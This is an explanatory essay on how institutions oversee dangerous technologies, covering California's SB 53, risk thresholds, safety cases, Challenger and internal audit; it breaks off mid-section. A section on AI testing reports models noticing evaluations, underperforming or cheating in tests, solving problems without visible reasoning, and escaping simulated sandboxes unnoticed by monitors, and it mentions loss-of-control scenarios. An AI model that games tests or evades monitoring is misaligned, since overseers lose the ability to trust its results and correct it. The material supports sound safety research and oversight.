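# How institutions govern the risks of advanced technologies

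## What the oversight of a dangerous technology has to do

Those who oversee a dangerous technology have to find out how it could cause harm, judge whether the danger is acceptable, decide whether the work may go on, and enforce that decision. Nuclear power stations, airliners and new medicines are all subject to such oversight, much of it decades old. Oversight of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is more recent. Governments held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, and the American states of California, New York and Illinois now have laws on the most capable AI models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these state laws.

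### Basic terms

In safety engineering, a hazard is a potential source of harm, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies the same definition to AI. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. A tank of chlorine is a hazard anywhere, but the risk is greater if it is beside a school rather than in a desert, or if its valve is corroded.

An AI model is a computer program that has learned from data how to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. This learning, called training, adjusts the model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine what the model does. Nobody sets those numbers by hand, which makes a model harder to inspect than a mechanical part such as a valve. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, found that researchers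 often cannot trace how a particular input led to a particular output.

A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time, but lawmakers need a more precise definition. California's frontier AI law, usually called SB 53, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later rounds of training, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). A developer can estimate that number before training starts, but it excludes the computing a model does when it answers, which developers now also increase to improve performance. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) instead defines frontier AI by ability, with no fixed threshold. Such a definition stays current as the technology changes, but makes it harder for a company to tell whether it applies.

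Catastrophic risk means a risk of very large harm from one event. SB 53 sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident to which a frontier model materially contributes. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it; or evaded the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes harm that builds up through thousands of small incidents.

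When an AI system evades control, the problem is partly one of alignment, which means making the system do what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. Training captures those intentions only in part. For example, a model may learn to predict the next word of a text, which is not quite the same as being the accurate and helpful assistant its developers want. Developers add safeguards afterwards, but these can fail in situations the training did not cover, such as a request in a language that was rare in the data.

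### Four tasks

Safety engineers usually describe their work as a sequence: identify the hazards, assess and control the risks, set an acceptable level of risk, and record the reasoning. This sequence does not specify who has the authority to say no. For institutions, it is more useful to separate finding hazards, judging them, deciding what to do about them, and enforcing the decision, and to ask who is responsible for each.

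Suppose that a large company in California has just trained a frontier model. Its staff test for hazards by, for example, trying to get usable help with a biological weapon from the model. Outside specialists or a government institute could run the same tests if they had access. If the model gives a novice some help, somebody must judge whether that is too much. Under SB 53 the company makes that judgment, using thresholds it has set for itself. A regulator could set the thresholds instead, or an independent auditor could make the judgment. Somebody must then decide whether to release the model, release it with more safeguards, or hold it back. The company doesn't need an agency's permission to release the model, as it would for a new medicine. In *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, Moses (2026) found that no state law sets a standard a frontier model must meet before release.

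Under California's SB 53, the company in effect finds the risks, judges them and decides what to do about them, while the state enforces the company's commitments. The law requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The duty to publish a framework begins at $500 million in yearly revenue, so for the smallest company under that duty, the maximum penalty per violation is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

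### What outsiders cannot see

Overseers get much of what they know from the people they oversee, a problem usually called information asymmetry. An AI developer knows what data went into a model, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did in internal tests. Outsiders rely on what the developer publishes. Some of the secrecy is justified, such as by the need to protect trade secrets and security, but it also keeps useful evidence from overseers. For example, researchers have shown that filtering the training data can keep a model from acquiring knowledge about biological threats, but an auditor who cannot see the data cannot check whether it was filtered.

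Few sceptics can afford to check a leading AI model by training it again, as they might repeat an experiment in many other sciences, because training costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Bengio and colleagues estimated that the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, which would take the largest training runs past $1 billion by 2027. Leading companies also have more capable models than those they have released, so researchers who study the public versions are studying weaker systems.

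SB 53 narrows this gap somewhat. A large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments by the day it releases a model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, by default every three months. The developer writes all of these documents. It may black out trade secrets and security details in what it publishes if it describes what it removed and keeps the full text for five years.

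*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) called for outside auditors to have on-site access from the start of development, including to the model's inner workings, and for developers to bear the burden of proving that their plans keep risk within acceptable limits. Under that burden, the company that knows the system best has to produce the evidence, typically as a structured argument called a safety case, but it still chooses which evidence to collect.

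An auditor who sees everything the developer sees could still misjudge a model, because the developer's own tests may be misleading. Models distinguish tests from real use more often than they did a few years ago, and in experiments some have performed below their true ability.

### Who gains and who bears the harm

A developer that goes ahead with a dangerous technology earns revenue soon, while much of any harm falls on other people, often later. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article on forty years of environmental and safety regulation, describes this as the normal pattern of innovation. For example, when an AI tool produces a fake sexual image of someone, the harm to that person does not appear in the accounts of the company that owns the tool.

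Courts could in principle make developers pay for the harm their technology causes. But victims may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and responsibility may lie with the firm that trained the model, the firm that built a product on it, the business that deployed the product, or the user. The damages from a catastrophe could also exceed everything the developer owns.

Competition makes the conflict of interest worse. A firm that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. Governments that regard AI as a source of national strength face a similar choice between caution and keeping up with other countries.

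People can interpret uncertain evidence too optimistically without acting in bad faith. *Social Control of Technological Risks* recounts an argument by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters about resources such as fisheries. When nobody knows how much fishing a stock can bear, political pressure leads officials to choose an optimistic estimate, and fleets overfish despite laws meant to restrain them. People may interpret ambiguous test results in the same way when those results could hold up a company's product launch.

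Developers have their own reasons to be cautious, since an accident could ruin them, and several leading AI companies have voluntarily adopted common safety measures. There is limited evidence on how well those measures work over the long term. Moving the decision to a government office does not guarantee independence either, because a regulator may come to serve the industry it oversees.

### The Collingridge dilemma

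David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still change it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 its design was easy to change, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. The chemist Arie Haagen-Smit showed in the 1950s how exhaust fumes produced the smog over Los Angeles, but by then jobs, cities and daily habits depended on cars. Collingridge called this dependence entrenchment.

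AI gives governments less time to respond because the best systems improve from month to month, while a major law takes years. Bengio and colleagues describe the resulting "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may entrench a useless or harmful rule, while one that waits for firm evidence may leave people exposed.

Collingridge recommended making decisions that people can correct, rather than trying to predict better. This means keeping several technical options open, favouring small units over large ones, avoiding heavy sunk costs, and choosing systems in which mistakes come to light quickly and cost little to fix. This approach sacrifices economies of scale. It also leaves a political gap because, as Genus and Stirling observe, Collingridge never explained how to decide who counts as an affected party or how to give those people real influence. The AI industry has so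 far done the opposite of what Collingridge advised. A few models, most of them from the United States and China, underlie products in health care, finance and education, and a fault in one model can reach every product built on it.

The dilemma does not hold in every case. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points to many hazards that regulators brought under control, often because a new technology did harm in a familiar way, as when a new engine emits known pollutants. The worst accidents in civil aviation and nuclear power are rare and hard to analyse in advance, but control was still strong because technically competent organisations ran a limited number of facilities or standardised designs, engineers built in redundant layers of protection, and hardly anyone opposed strict safety rules in principle. Regulators have had more trouble where the mechanism of harm was previously unknown,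 as with the gases that damaged the ozone layer, where the harm depends on how people choose to use a technology, or where one name covers a loose group of techniques. The article puts AI in this last category.

Frontier AI shares some of the advantages that make nuclear power easier to oversee. Few companies can afford to train the largest models, so an overseer has few places to watch, at least until a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. But frontier AI lacks the agreement that nuclear power has. An executive order of December 2025 told the US attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). By late November 2026, Congress had passed no statute to settle the matter.

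### When one error may be irreversible

Engineers learned much of what they know about safety from failures. Investigators study a crash, find the cracked part and have the design changed. This works when people notice the error, survive it and can correct it. The aviation industry gets many such lessons by tracking small failures that hurt nobody, and fatal accidents have declined for decades.

When disasters are rare, a long record without one is weak evidence that a plant is safe. A plant with a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster each year has about a 95% chance of running for 50 years without one. For a plant ten times safer, the chance is more than 99%. An inspector who knows only that both plants have run for 50 years without a disaster has almost no way to tell which is safer.

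Even a terrible accident usually leaves people able to learn from it. The fire and meltdown at Chernobyl in 1986 killed roughly 35 people within a short time and was projected to cause about 4,000 later cancer deaths, but the world's other reactor operators could study what had gone wrong. Loss of control over an advanced AI system might not leave that chance. Bengio and colleagues warned in a 2024 paper that an autonomous system with goals its developers never intended might copy itself across computer networks and gain money and influence, until human intervention no longer worked. The likelihood of this is uncertain, and the World Internet Conference notes that people understand little about the conditions that could trigger it. Checking beforehand is justified even if the probability is not high, because a loss of control could leave no second attempt.

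Testing a model before deployment can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out, because a model that doesn't show the ability in one setting may show it in a slightly different one. Bengio and colleagues concluded that decisions based on such tests need large safety margins. The World Internet Conference recommends setting capability thresholds before deployment and keeping the means to take over, roll back or shut down a system afterward.

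A good outcome also does not prove that the judgement behind it was good. In the 1970s biologists halted some experiments on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources, while experts assessed the danger. They then resumed the experiments under tighter laboratory rules. Physicists considered whether collisions in new particle accelerators could start a process that would destroy the Earth, and went ahead. No disaster followed in either case. *Social Control of Technological Risks* leaves open whether these were sound assessments or lucky gambles, because the experts had so little evidence.

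### The forms that oversight takes

An internal safety team works inside the developer, so it has the best information but the least independence. Outside auditors and evaluators belong to a separate organisation, though embedded evaluators have access like that of the developer's employees. A dedicated agency is a public body with legal powers over one technology or type of hazard. Staged review divides a project with gates, which work may not pass until it meets stated conditions. Incident reporting alerts the authorities to failures that earlier checks missed, and emergency powers allow them to stop a system. International agencies and joint projects cover harms that cross borders.

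Real systems combine these forms. In California, SB 53 relies on both the developer's own staff and a state office. The developer must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days, and if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. A separate law, SB 813, provides for government-approved private auditors, but hiring them is voluntary. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to prepare recommendations on compulsory verification, embedded auditors and kill switches, Moses reports.

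Countries seem to find it easier to set up oversight bodies than to equip them. The World Internet Conference assessed the readiness of 24 countries, using public information up to the end of August 2026. Most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in testing models and verifying compliance. Fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

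## How risk is estimated and judged acceptable

An oversight body needs a way to estimate the likelihood of a disaster and a rule for what likelihood is acceptable. Nuclear and aviation engineers have had both for decades. Their methods work best where people have recorded many failures of a system's parts, and nobody has such a record for frontier AI.

### Probabilistic risk assessment

Disasters in a well-run industry are too rare for engineers to measure their frequency directly. Engineers instead use probabilistic risk assessment, in which they calculate how often to expect a disaster using the rates of smaller failures that happen often enough to measure.

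The engineers list the initiating events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe or a power cut, and estimate how often each one happens. For each event they draw an event tree, a diagram that branches at every barrier meant to stop the accident, with one branch for success and one for failure. They take the barriers' failure rates from tests and maintenance records where they can. If a barrier has no record of failure, they estimate its rate with a fault tree, which works backwards from the failure to the broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. They multiply the frequency of the initiating event by the probability of each branch along a path to get the frequency of that path. They then add up the frequencies of all the paths that end in an accident to get the accident frequency for the whole plant.

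Suppose that the cooling pump at a chemical plant stops about once in ten years. An automatic system should then shut down the reaction, but it fails 1 time in 100. An operator can still open a relief valve by hand, and that fails 1 time in 50. The plant has an accident only if all three things go wrong:

0.1 per year × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.00002 per year

That is one accident in 50,000 years. Nobody could observe a rate this low directly, but people can observe each of the three numbers used to calculate it. The calculation also helps managers compare improvements. A pump that stops half as often would halve the accident rate, and so would a relief valve that fails half as often.

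The multiplication is valid only if the barriers fail independently. They would not if, for example, one power cut could disable both. The total also leaves out any initiating event that nobody thought of, so it tends to be too low.

### Risk thresholds and "as low as reasonably practicable"

Whether a plant with that accident rate should run depends on the risk threshold, a limit on how likely a given harm may be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reviews the limits other industries use. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Britain's nuclear regulator has two limits for the risk that a plant kills a member of the public. A risk above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million a year is "broadly acceptable". If an accident at the hypothetical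 chemical plant were certain to kill a particular neighbour, that neighbour's risk would be 1 in 50,000 a year, between the two limits.

In that middle range, many industries require operators to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The rule comes from a British workplace safety law of 1974. An operator must keep adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. Suppose a third barrier at the chemical plant would stop nine in ten of the remaining accidents. Over 40 years it would prevent 0.00072 accidents on average. If an accident would do £1 billion of harm, the barrier is worth about £720,000. The operator would probably have to install it if it cost £1 million, which is more than the benefit but not grossly so. The operator could refuse if it cost £100 million. Costs between these two are open to argument,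 and critics have called the rule vague. Others complain that it makes companies too cautious and holds back innovation.

Few regulators seem to have set their limits by weighing costs against benefits. Koessler and colleagues found that most copied them from another industry or country. Many therefore agree on 1 in a million a year as the limit for one person's risk of death. But regulators disagree widely about large accidents. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable annual probability ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. This difference comes partly from how much people value the activity and how much they fear a large disaster, so better engineering data would not settle it.

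It also matters whether a limit applies to each type of risk or to the total. Without a limit on the total, a company could divide its risks into many categories and stay just under the limit in each. American launch regulators once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which left the permitted total about the same.

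### Piper Alpha and the safety case

On 6 July 1988 an explosion and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the British part of the North Sea, and killed 167 men. The oil and gas lines ruptured one by one and fed flames about 200 metres high, according to the Loss Prevention Bulletin. A week later the government appointed a judge, Lord Cullen, to lead a public inquiry. The inquiry sat for 180 days, and the energy secretary presented its report to Parliament on 12 November 1990 (Hansard, 1990).

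Those in charge of Piper Alpha had counted on emergency shutdown valves and a limited water deluge system, but the first explosion wrecked both. Cullen said in a later speech that they had never systematically identified the hazards and had "merely relied on a qualitative opinion". The Press and Journal's *Piper Alpha Cullen report left no stone unturned* quotes his verdict of "a dangerously superficial approach".

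Until then, the government had applied one rigid set of rules to every North Sea installation and sent inspectors to enforce it, as Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991) describes. An operator could follow every rule and still run a platform that was dangerous in ways the rules did not cover. Cullen's central recommendation was that the operator or owner of every installation should have to write a safety case and submit it for acceptance, according to *A guide to the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005* by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. Regulations made in 1992 put this into law.

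This moved the burden of proof to the operator. An inspector no longer had to find a fault to stop a platform from operating. The operator had to assess the risks and demonstrate how it would control them, as a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1996). After a transition period, it could not lawfully operate without an accepted safety case.

A safety case starts from a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. For the invented chemical plant, the main claim might be that the risk to neighbours is as low as reasonably practicable. The operator would have to show that the list of initiating events is complete, that each barrier is as reliable as stated, that the barriers fail independently, and that further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. Pump records would support the claim about reliability, and a study of the wiring would support the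 claim about independence. A reviewer can accept the arithmetic and still reject the case because, for example, the wiring study left out the backup generator.

Companies write their own safety cases, and a company can satisfy a procedure without facing its worst problems. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) cite research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, even though the industry formally complied with procedures. They still think safety cases can carry over from nuclear power to AI, now that researchers have better catalogues of what could go wrong.

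### Two estimates for the space shuttle

NASA had plenty of technical data on the space shuttle, but its staff still disagreed a thousandfold about the danger. The shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official accident report, the physicist Richard Feynman compared estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on one flight. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 and managers at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could expect to lose one shuttle in 300 years of daily launches.

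Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, was responsible for protecting people on the ground from stray rockets. He had counted nearly 2,900 past flights of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 had failed, about 1 in 25. Feynman allowed for the early faults of new designs and for careful inspection, and thought a failure rate a little below 1 in 100 might be possible, but probably not 1 in 1,000. Each shuttle had two such rockets, which doubled the risk. NASA officials replied that the record came from unmanned rockets, and that with people on board the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant it was close to 1 or ought to be.

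Engineers disagreed with each other, as well as with managers, about the risk of a main engine failure. NASA's engineers at the Marshall centre estimated the chance at 1 in 300, engineers at the manufacturer at 1 in 10,000, and NASA management again at 1 in 100,000. Feynman made a rough estimate from the test record, using explicit assumptions that others could dispute. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three times in the second half. He assumed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring one more unexpected failure and that each flight would run an engine for about 500 seconds, which gave a chance of 1 in 500 per engine per flight.

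The managers' confidence also came from misreading warnings. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the rocket joints. The seals were not supposed to erode at all, but officials treated each safe return as evidence that the erosion was tolerable. In one case the erosion was a third as deep as the cut that made a seal fail in an experiment, and officials called this a "safety factor of three". Feynman compared it to a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The design has already failed, even though the bridge is still standing. A seal failure later destroyed Challenger.

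Feynman suggested that the managers may have exaggerated the shuttle's reliability to keep government money coming, or may have believed their figure because they communicated so badly with their own engineers. NASA flew 135 shuttle missions in all and lost two, about 1 in 68, close to the engineers' estimate.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds for AI

Feynman could check the managers' figure against thousands of rocket flights. Frontier AI has no comparable record of catastrophes, and developers have mostly avoided estimating how likely one is. Instead, they use capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger stricter safeguards or review.

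A risk threshold for AI might require that releasing a model not raise the chance of a successful biological attack by more than 0.01 percentage points. A capability threshold for the same danger might be that the model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, which the developer can test directly. But the danger also depends on how many people want to carry out such an attack, whether they can get access to the model, and how well society has prepared. A capability threshold leaves out these factors, so it may be too strict for one hazard and too loose for another.

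Koessler and colleagues recommend using both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable. It would then trace the steps by which a model's abilities could lead to harm, as engineers do with event trees, and find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, which the company would mainly rely on when deciding whether to go ahead. The researchers think regulators have the best claim to set the risk limit, since people outside the company bear much of the risk.

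Estimating the risk is the hardest step, because past incidents provide little data and no single organisation has all the relevant information. Companies know what their models can do, while governments have the intelligence on who might misuse them. A company also has a reason to produce a low estimate if a high one would delay its product. One remedy is to have a different assessor estimate each part of the risk, so that each sees only one step and cannot easily steer the total. For a biological attack, one assessor would estimate how much the model helps with forming the idea, and others would do the same for acquiring, growing, preparing and releasing the agent.

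The company must also choose what to compare its model with. If rivals already sell similar models, a new one may add little risk. But if every company reasons this way, and also counts the models it expects rivals to release, each can justify recklessness by pointing to the others.

Capability thresholds can be vague too. In November 2026 the developer Anthropic published test results for its model Claude Mythos 5.2. Expert teams had used the model to plan biology projects, and graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the company's Opus 5.5. No plan had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached its next biology threshold. The commentator thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but asked what higher number would have changed that conclusion. Without a number set in advance,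 the company decides whether a model has reached the threshold after seeing the results, when it knows what a delay would cost.

### What clean tests can prove

Suppose a developer gives a model 300 chances to misbehave, and it never does. If the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of 300 clean tests is (1 − p)^300. For a failure rate of 1 percent, that is 4.9 percent, so a model that fails at least 1 percent of the time would pass all 300 tests less than one time in 20. Statisticians therefore put the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the failure rate at about 1 percent. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean tests.

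The result does not show that the failure rate is zero, and neither does a plant's long record without a disaster. The model might never fail, or it might fail 1 time in 200.

Showing that a model fails at most 1 percent of the time may be enough when the failures are clumsy answers, but it is almost useless when a failure could be catastrophic. A model that handles 100 million requests a day could fail a million times daily and still be within that limit. To show a failure rate below 1 in a million, the developer would need about 3 million tests without a failure. Showing through flights alone that an aircraft meets aviation's standard of one failure in a billion flight-hours would take about 3 billion hours, or some 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Aircraft engineers avoid this by testing parts separately and combining the results. AI developers cannot do the same, because nobody knows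 how to divide a large model into parts with known failure rates.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and representative. If the developer rewords one request 300 times, the model may respond to all of them in the same way, in which case the 300 tests provide little more evidence than one. Tests are representative if they resemble the situations in which the model will be used. Tests that use ordinary requests are poor evidence of how the model will respond to an attacker who spends weeks looking for the one wording that works.

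### Whether a model behaves in tests as it does in use

Even a realistic set of tasks can mislead evaluators if the model notices the test and acts differently. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests frontier models before their release. In December 2026, AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening. In 96 percent of cases in one test it covers, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 also reported this result in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026).

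A model can suspect a test and still behave as it would anywhere else, so the 96 percent is not the share of results that are wrong. Anthropic's own audit came closer to measuring the effect. An automated review that drew on the model's internal states found that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objected that the company had done little to estimate how much the model's behaviour had changed, or whether it had changed for better or worse.

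AI models can behave better or worse in a test than in real use. OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real programming work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Many of the models had apparently misjudged what the test was for. They succeeded 61 percent of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 23 percent when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. The researchers matched test cases to real ones only roughly, and six models is a small sample. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* points out that the models that scored better in the test also tended to do better in real use. The test was therefore useful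 for ranking the models, but it was a poor measure of how often any one of them would fail.

Tests of ability have a similar problem, because a model that finds a loophole in a hard task can look more able than it is. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found cheating in all of the institute's capability tests.

To learn whether a model suspects it is being tested, evaluators often read the reasoning it writes before answering, but this evidence is becoming less reliable. In AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. The institute also told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning.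 In the weakest sandbox, a version of Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards got out unnoticed in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models, though it refused to try in 64 percent of runs. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly against misbehaviour that requires a lot of reasoning. But in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) wrote that some of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening faster than they had expected.

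For a developer with 300 clean tests, the 1 percent limit therefore applies to the model's behaviour in tests, and somebody has to judge how far it carries over to real use. Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, proposes measuring how well a model can evade detection and using that to decide how much a clean result should count. This would help reviewers weigh the evidence in a safety case, but would not give them the model's failure rate in real use.

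### Rough numbers and false precision

A company that releases an AI model accepts some level of risk whether or not anyone writes it down. Some people conclude that nobody should put a probability on an AI catastrophe yet, but Koessler and colleagues argue that a limit stated in advance makes it harder for the company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. Numbers also let the company compare a cyberattack with a biological attack, and spend its safety budget where it would prevent the most harm. They also reveal disagreements, such as when two people call a risk "low" but one means 1 in 100 and the other 1 in 100,000.

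A rough estimate can be enough to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Suppose assessors put the chance of a disaster between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, and the limit is 1 in a million. Even the lowest estimate is 1,000 times the limit. A rough estimate is a problem when its range includes the limit, as it often will for AI. For example, assessors might estimate the chance of a biological attack by multiplying the probabilities of its five steps. If they could be wrong by a factor of three on each step, the result could be too high or too low by a factor of 243.

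Critics reply that a figure built this way gives false precision to a guess. In NASA's formula for the erosion of its seals, damage rose with heat to the power of 0.58. Officials relied on the formula even though analysts had chosen the exponent to fit scattered data, and some measurements were twice what it predicted. A company under commercial pressure could use the uncertainty to reach the number it wants, with what Koessler and colleagues call "an added veneer of plausibility".

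The shuttle's history supports the critics about the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000, but another rough number, a count of failed rockets, showed how implausible that estimate was. Feynman could explain where the count came from and what would change it. An AI developer can meet the same standard by publishing a range, the assumptions behind it and the evidence for each step. The range for the worst harms may be too wide to inform a decision, in which case the developer should report that instead of choosing a figure from the middle.

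Koessler and colleagues would let risk estimates inform decisions but not determine them until estimation methods improve. If an estimate exceeded the limit, the company might have to tell its board or a regulator, or run further tests with outside evaluators. The regulator would then have to check the company's reasoning, and might need to make its own estimate.

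## Safety teams and board oversight inside the company

Company staff produce a risk estimate, argue about it and decide how much to tell their superiors before a regulator sees it. Engineers often know about a fault long before the directors do. Internal oversight depends on getting that knowledge to someone with the power and willingness to stop the work.

### The three lines model

Many large companies divide risk management according to the three lines model, which older texts call the "three lines of defense". The first line runs the activity and manages its risks. The second line gives the first specialist help, monitors it and challenges it. The third line is internal audit, a unit outside management that checks the work of the other two and reports to the board of directors. The board can replace the chief executive, so a warning that reaches it can change what the company does.

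Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, worked out who would do each job at an AI developer.

| Line | Who does the work | Whom they report to |
|---|---|---|
| First | Research leads and product managers, under the executive in charge of research or products | The chief executive and the board |
| Second | Risk managers under a chief risk officer, with legal and compliance staff | The chief executive and the board's risk committee |
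| Third | Internal auditors under a chief audit executive | The board's audit committee |

Suppose an engineer discovers a flaw in a new model's safety tests. The testers gave the model too few attempts at each task, so the results understate how much it could help someone build a biological weapon. The engineer would normally tell the research lead, who could repeat the tests or take the problem to the executive in charge of research. If the lead has a launch date to meet and does nothing, the engineer can go to the risk team. Its head, the chief risk officer, can raise the matter with the chief executive and the board's risk committee. The engineer can also go to the internal auditors, who would check whether the company's other tests have the same flaw and report to the audit committee without needing management's approval. The chief risk officer then tells the board how large the risk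 is, and the head of audit tells it how far to trust that assessment.

Boards need their own source of information because outside directors work part-time and learn most of what they know from the executives they supervise. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Directors reportedly felt that he had withheld important information from them and even lied. After an outcry inside and outside the company, Altman returned and some directors had to resign. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) treats the episode as a warning about what happens when a board and its executives know different things. He concedes that nobody can tell whether internal auditors would have changed the outcome.

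The model is popular, but there is little evidence that it works. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75 percent of those who knew the model said that their organisation followed it. Yet Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The nearest evidence, from a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, covered only internal audit. Managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. Banks have used the model widely and still had scandals, though they may have applied it badly.

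Critics of the model have several explanations for such failures. Companies often reward the first line for profit rather than caution. The second line may lack the expertise to challenge the first, and may not realise that it sees only what the first line chooses to show. Because three groups are responsible for a risk, each may assume that another has dealt with it.

### Internal auditors at an AI developer

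Some developers' safety policies have required them to pause work if their safeguards are too weak for a model's abilities. A pause is expensive, so the staff who judge the safeguards have a strong reason to find them adequate. Schuett suggests that internal auditors attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to see whether the company is following its policy or only completing the formal steps. They could also ask how the company chose its tests, and challenge optimistic readings of the results. They could try to predict later results from an early batch to learn how well the tests generalise.

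An outside auditor could do some of this, but usually visits for a limited time, knows less about the company and may not have access to unreleased research. Schuett therefore wants both kinds of audit. In 2022 the large technology companies already had internal auditors, but they often neglected AI's risks to society. Smaller developers such as OpenAI usually had no internal auditors.

Schuett concedes that internal audit would slow companies down. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and testing before it released GPT-4 in 2023. Auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of its methods, and repeating the work could have added weeks or months. But Schuett argues that a delay can also serve the company's interest. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $100 billion in market value after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration.

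The other limits are harder to address. Senior managers often find informal ways to influence officially independent auditors. In other industries, people complain that internal auditors step in too late or side with managers. The benefits also depend on the auditors' ability, and few people know both auditing and frontier AI. Schuett concludes that governments should not rely on developers to set up internal audit voluntarily.

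### What gives a safety team authority

A company can have all three lines of defence on its organisation chart and still leave its safety staff powerless. If their salaries come from the budget of the project they check, its managers can cut the team after an unwelcome report. A separate budget helps only if the company honours it. OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured, then dissolved the team within a year. Safety staff also need access to raw test results, because a summary from the product team may leave out the tests that went badly.

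The safety team also needs to be able to raise objections with somebody who is not responsible for the product, because a product manager with a launch date has a reason to play them down. Those objections are still only advice unless the team can delay the work. The strongest arrangement stops work until the safety team approves it, while a weaker one lets work continue unless the team persuades somebody to stop it.

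Finally, oversight depends on someone being willing to object. Schuett imagines a research lead threatening to fire an engineer for reporting early signs of power-seeking in a model. Internal auditors could take the engineer's complaint to the board. Because the auditors work inside the company, the engineer would not have to reveal dangerous technical details to outsiders.

### The night before the Challenger launch

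NASA's two shuttle disasters show what can happen when some of these conditions are missing. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, tried to stop the next morning's launch of Challenger. The forecast was for temperatures below freezing, and they feared the cold would make the rubber seals in the booster joints too stiff to work. In a conference call with NASA, they recommended waiting until it was at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest launch so far. After that launch, they had found that hot gas had leaked past the seals.

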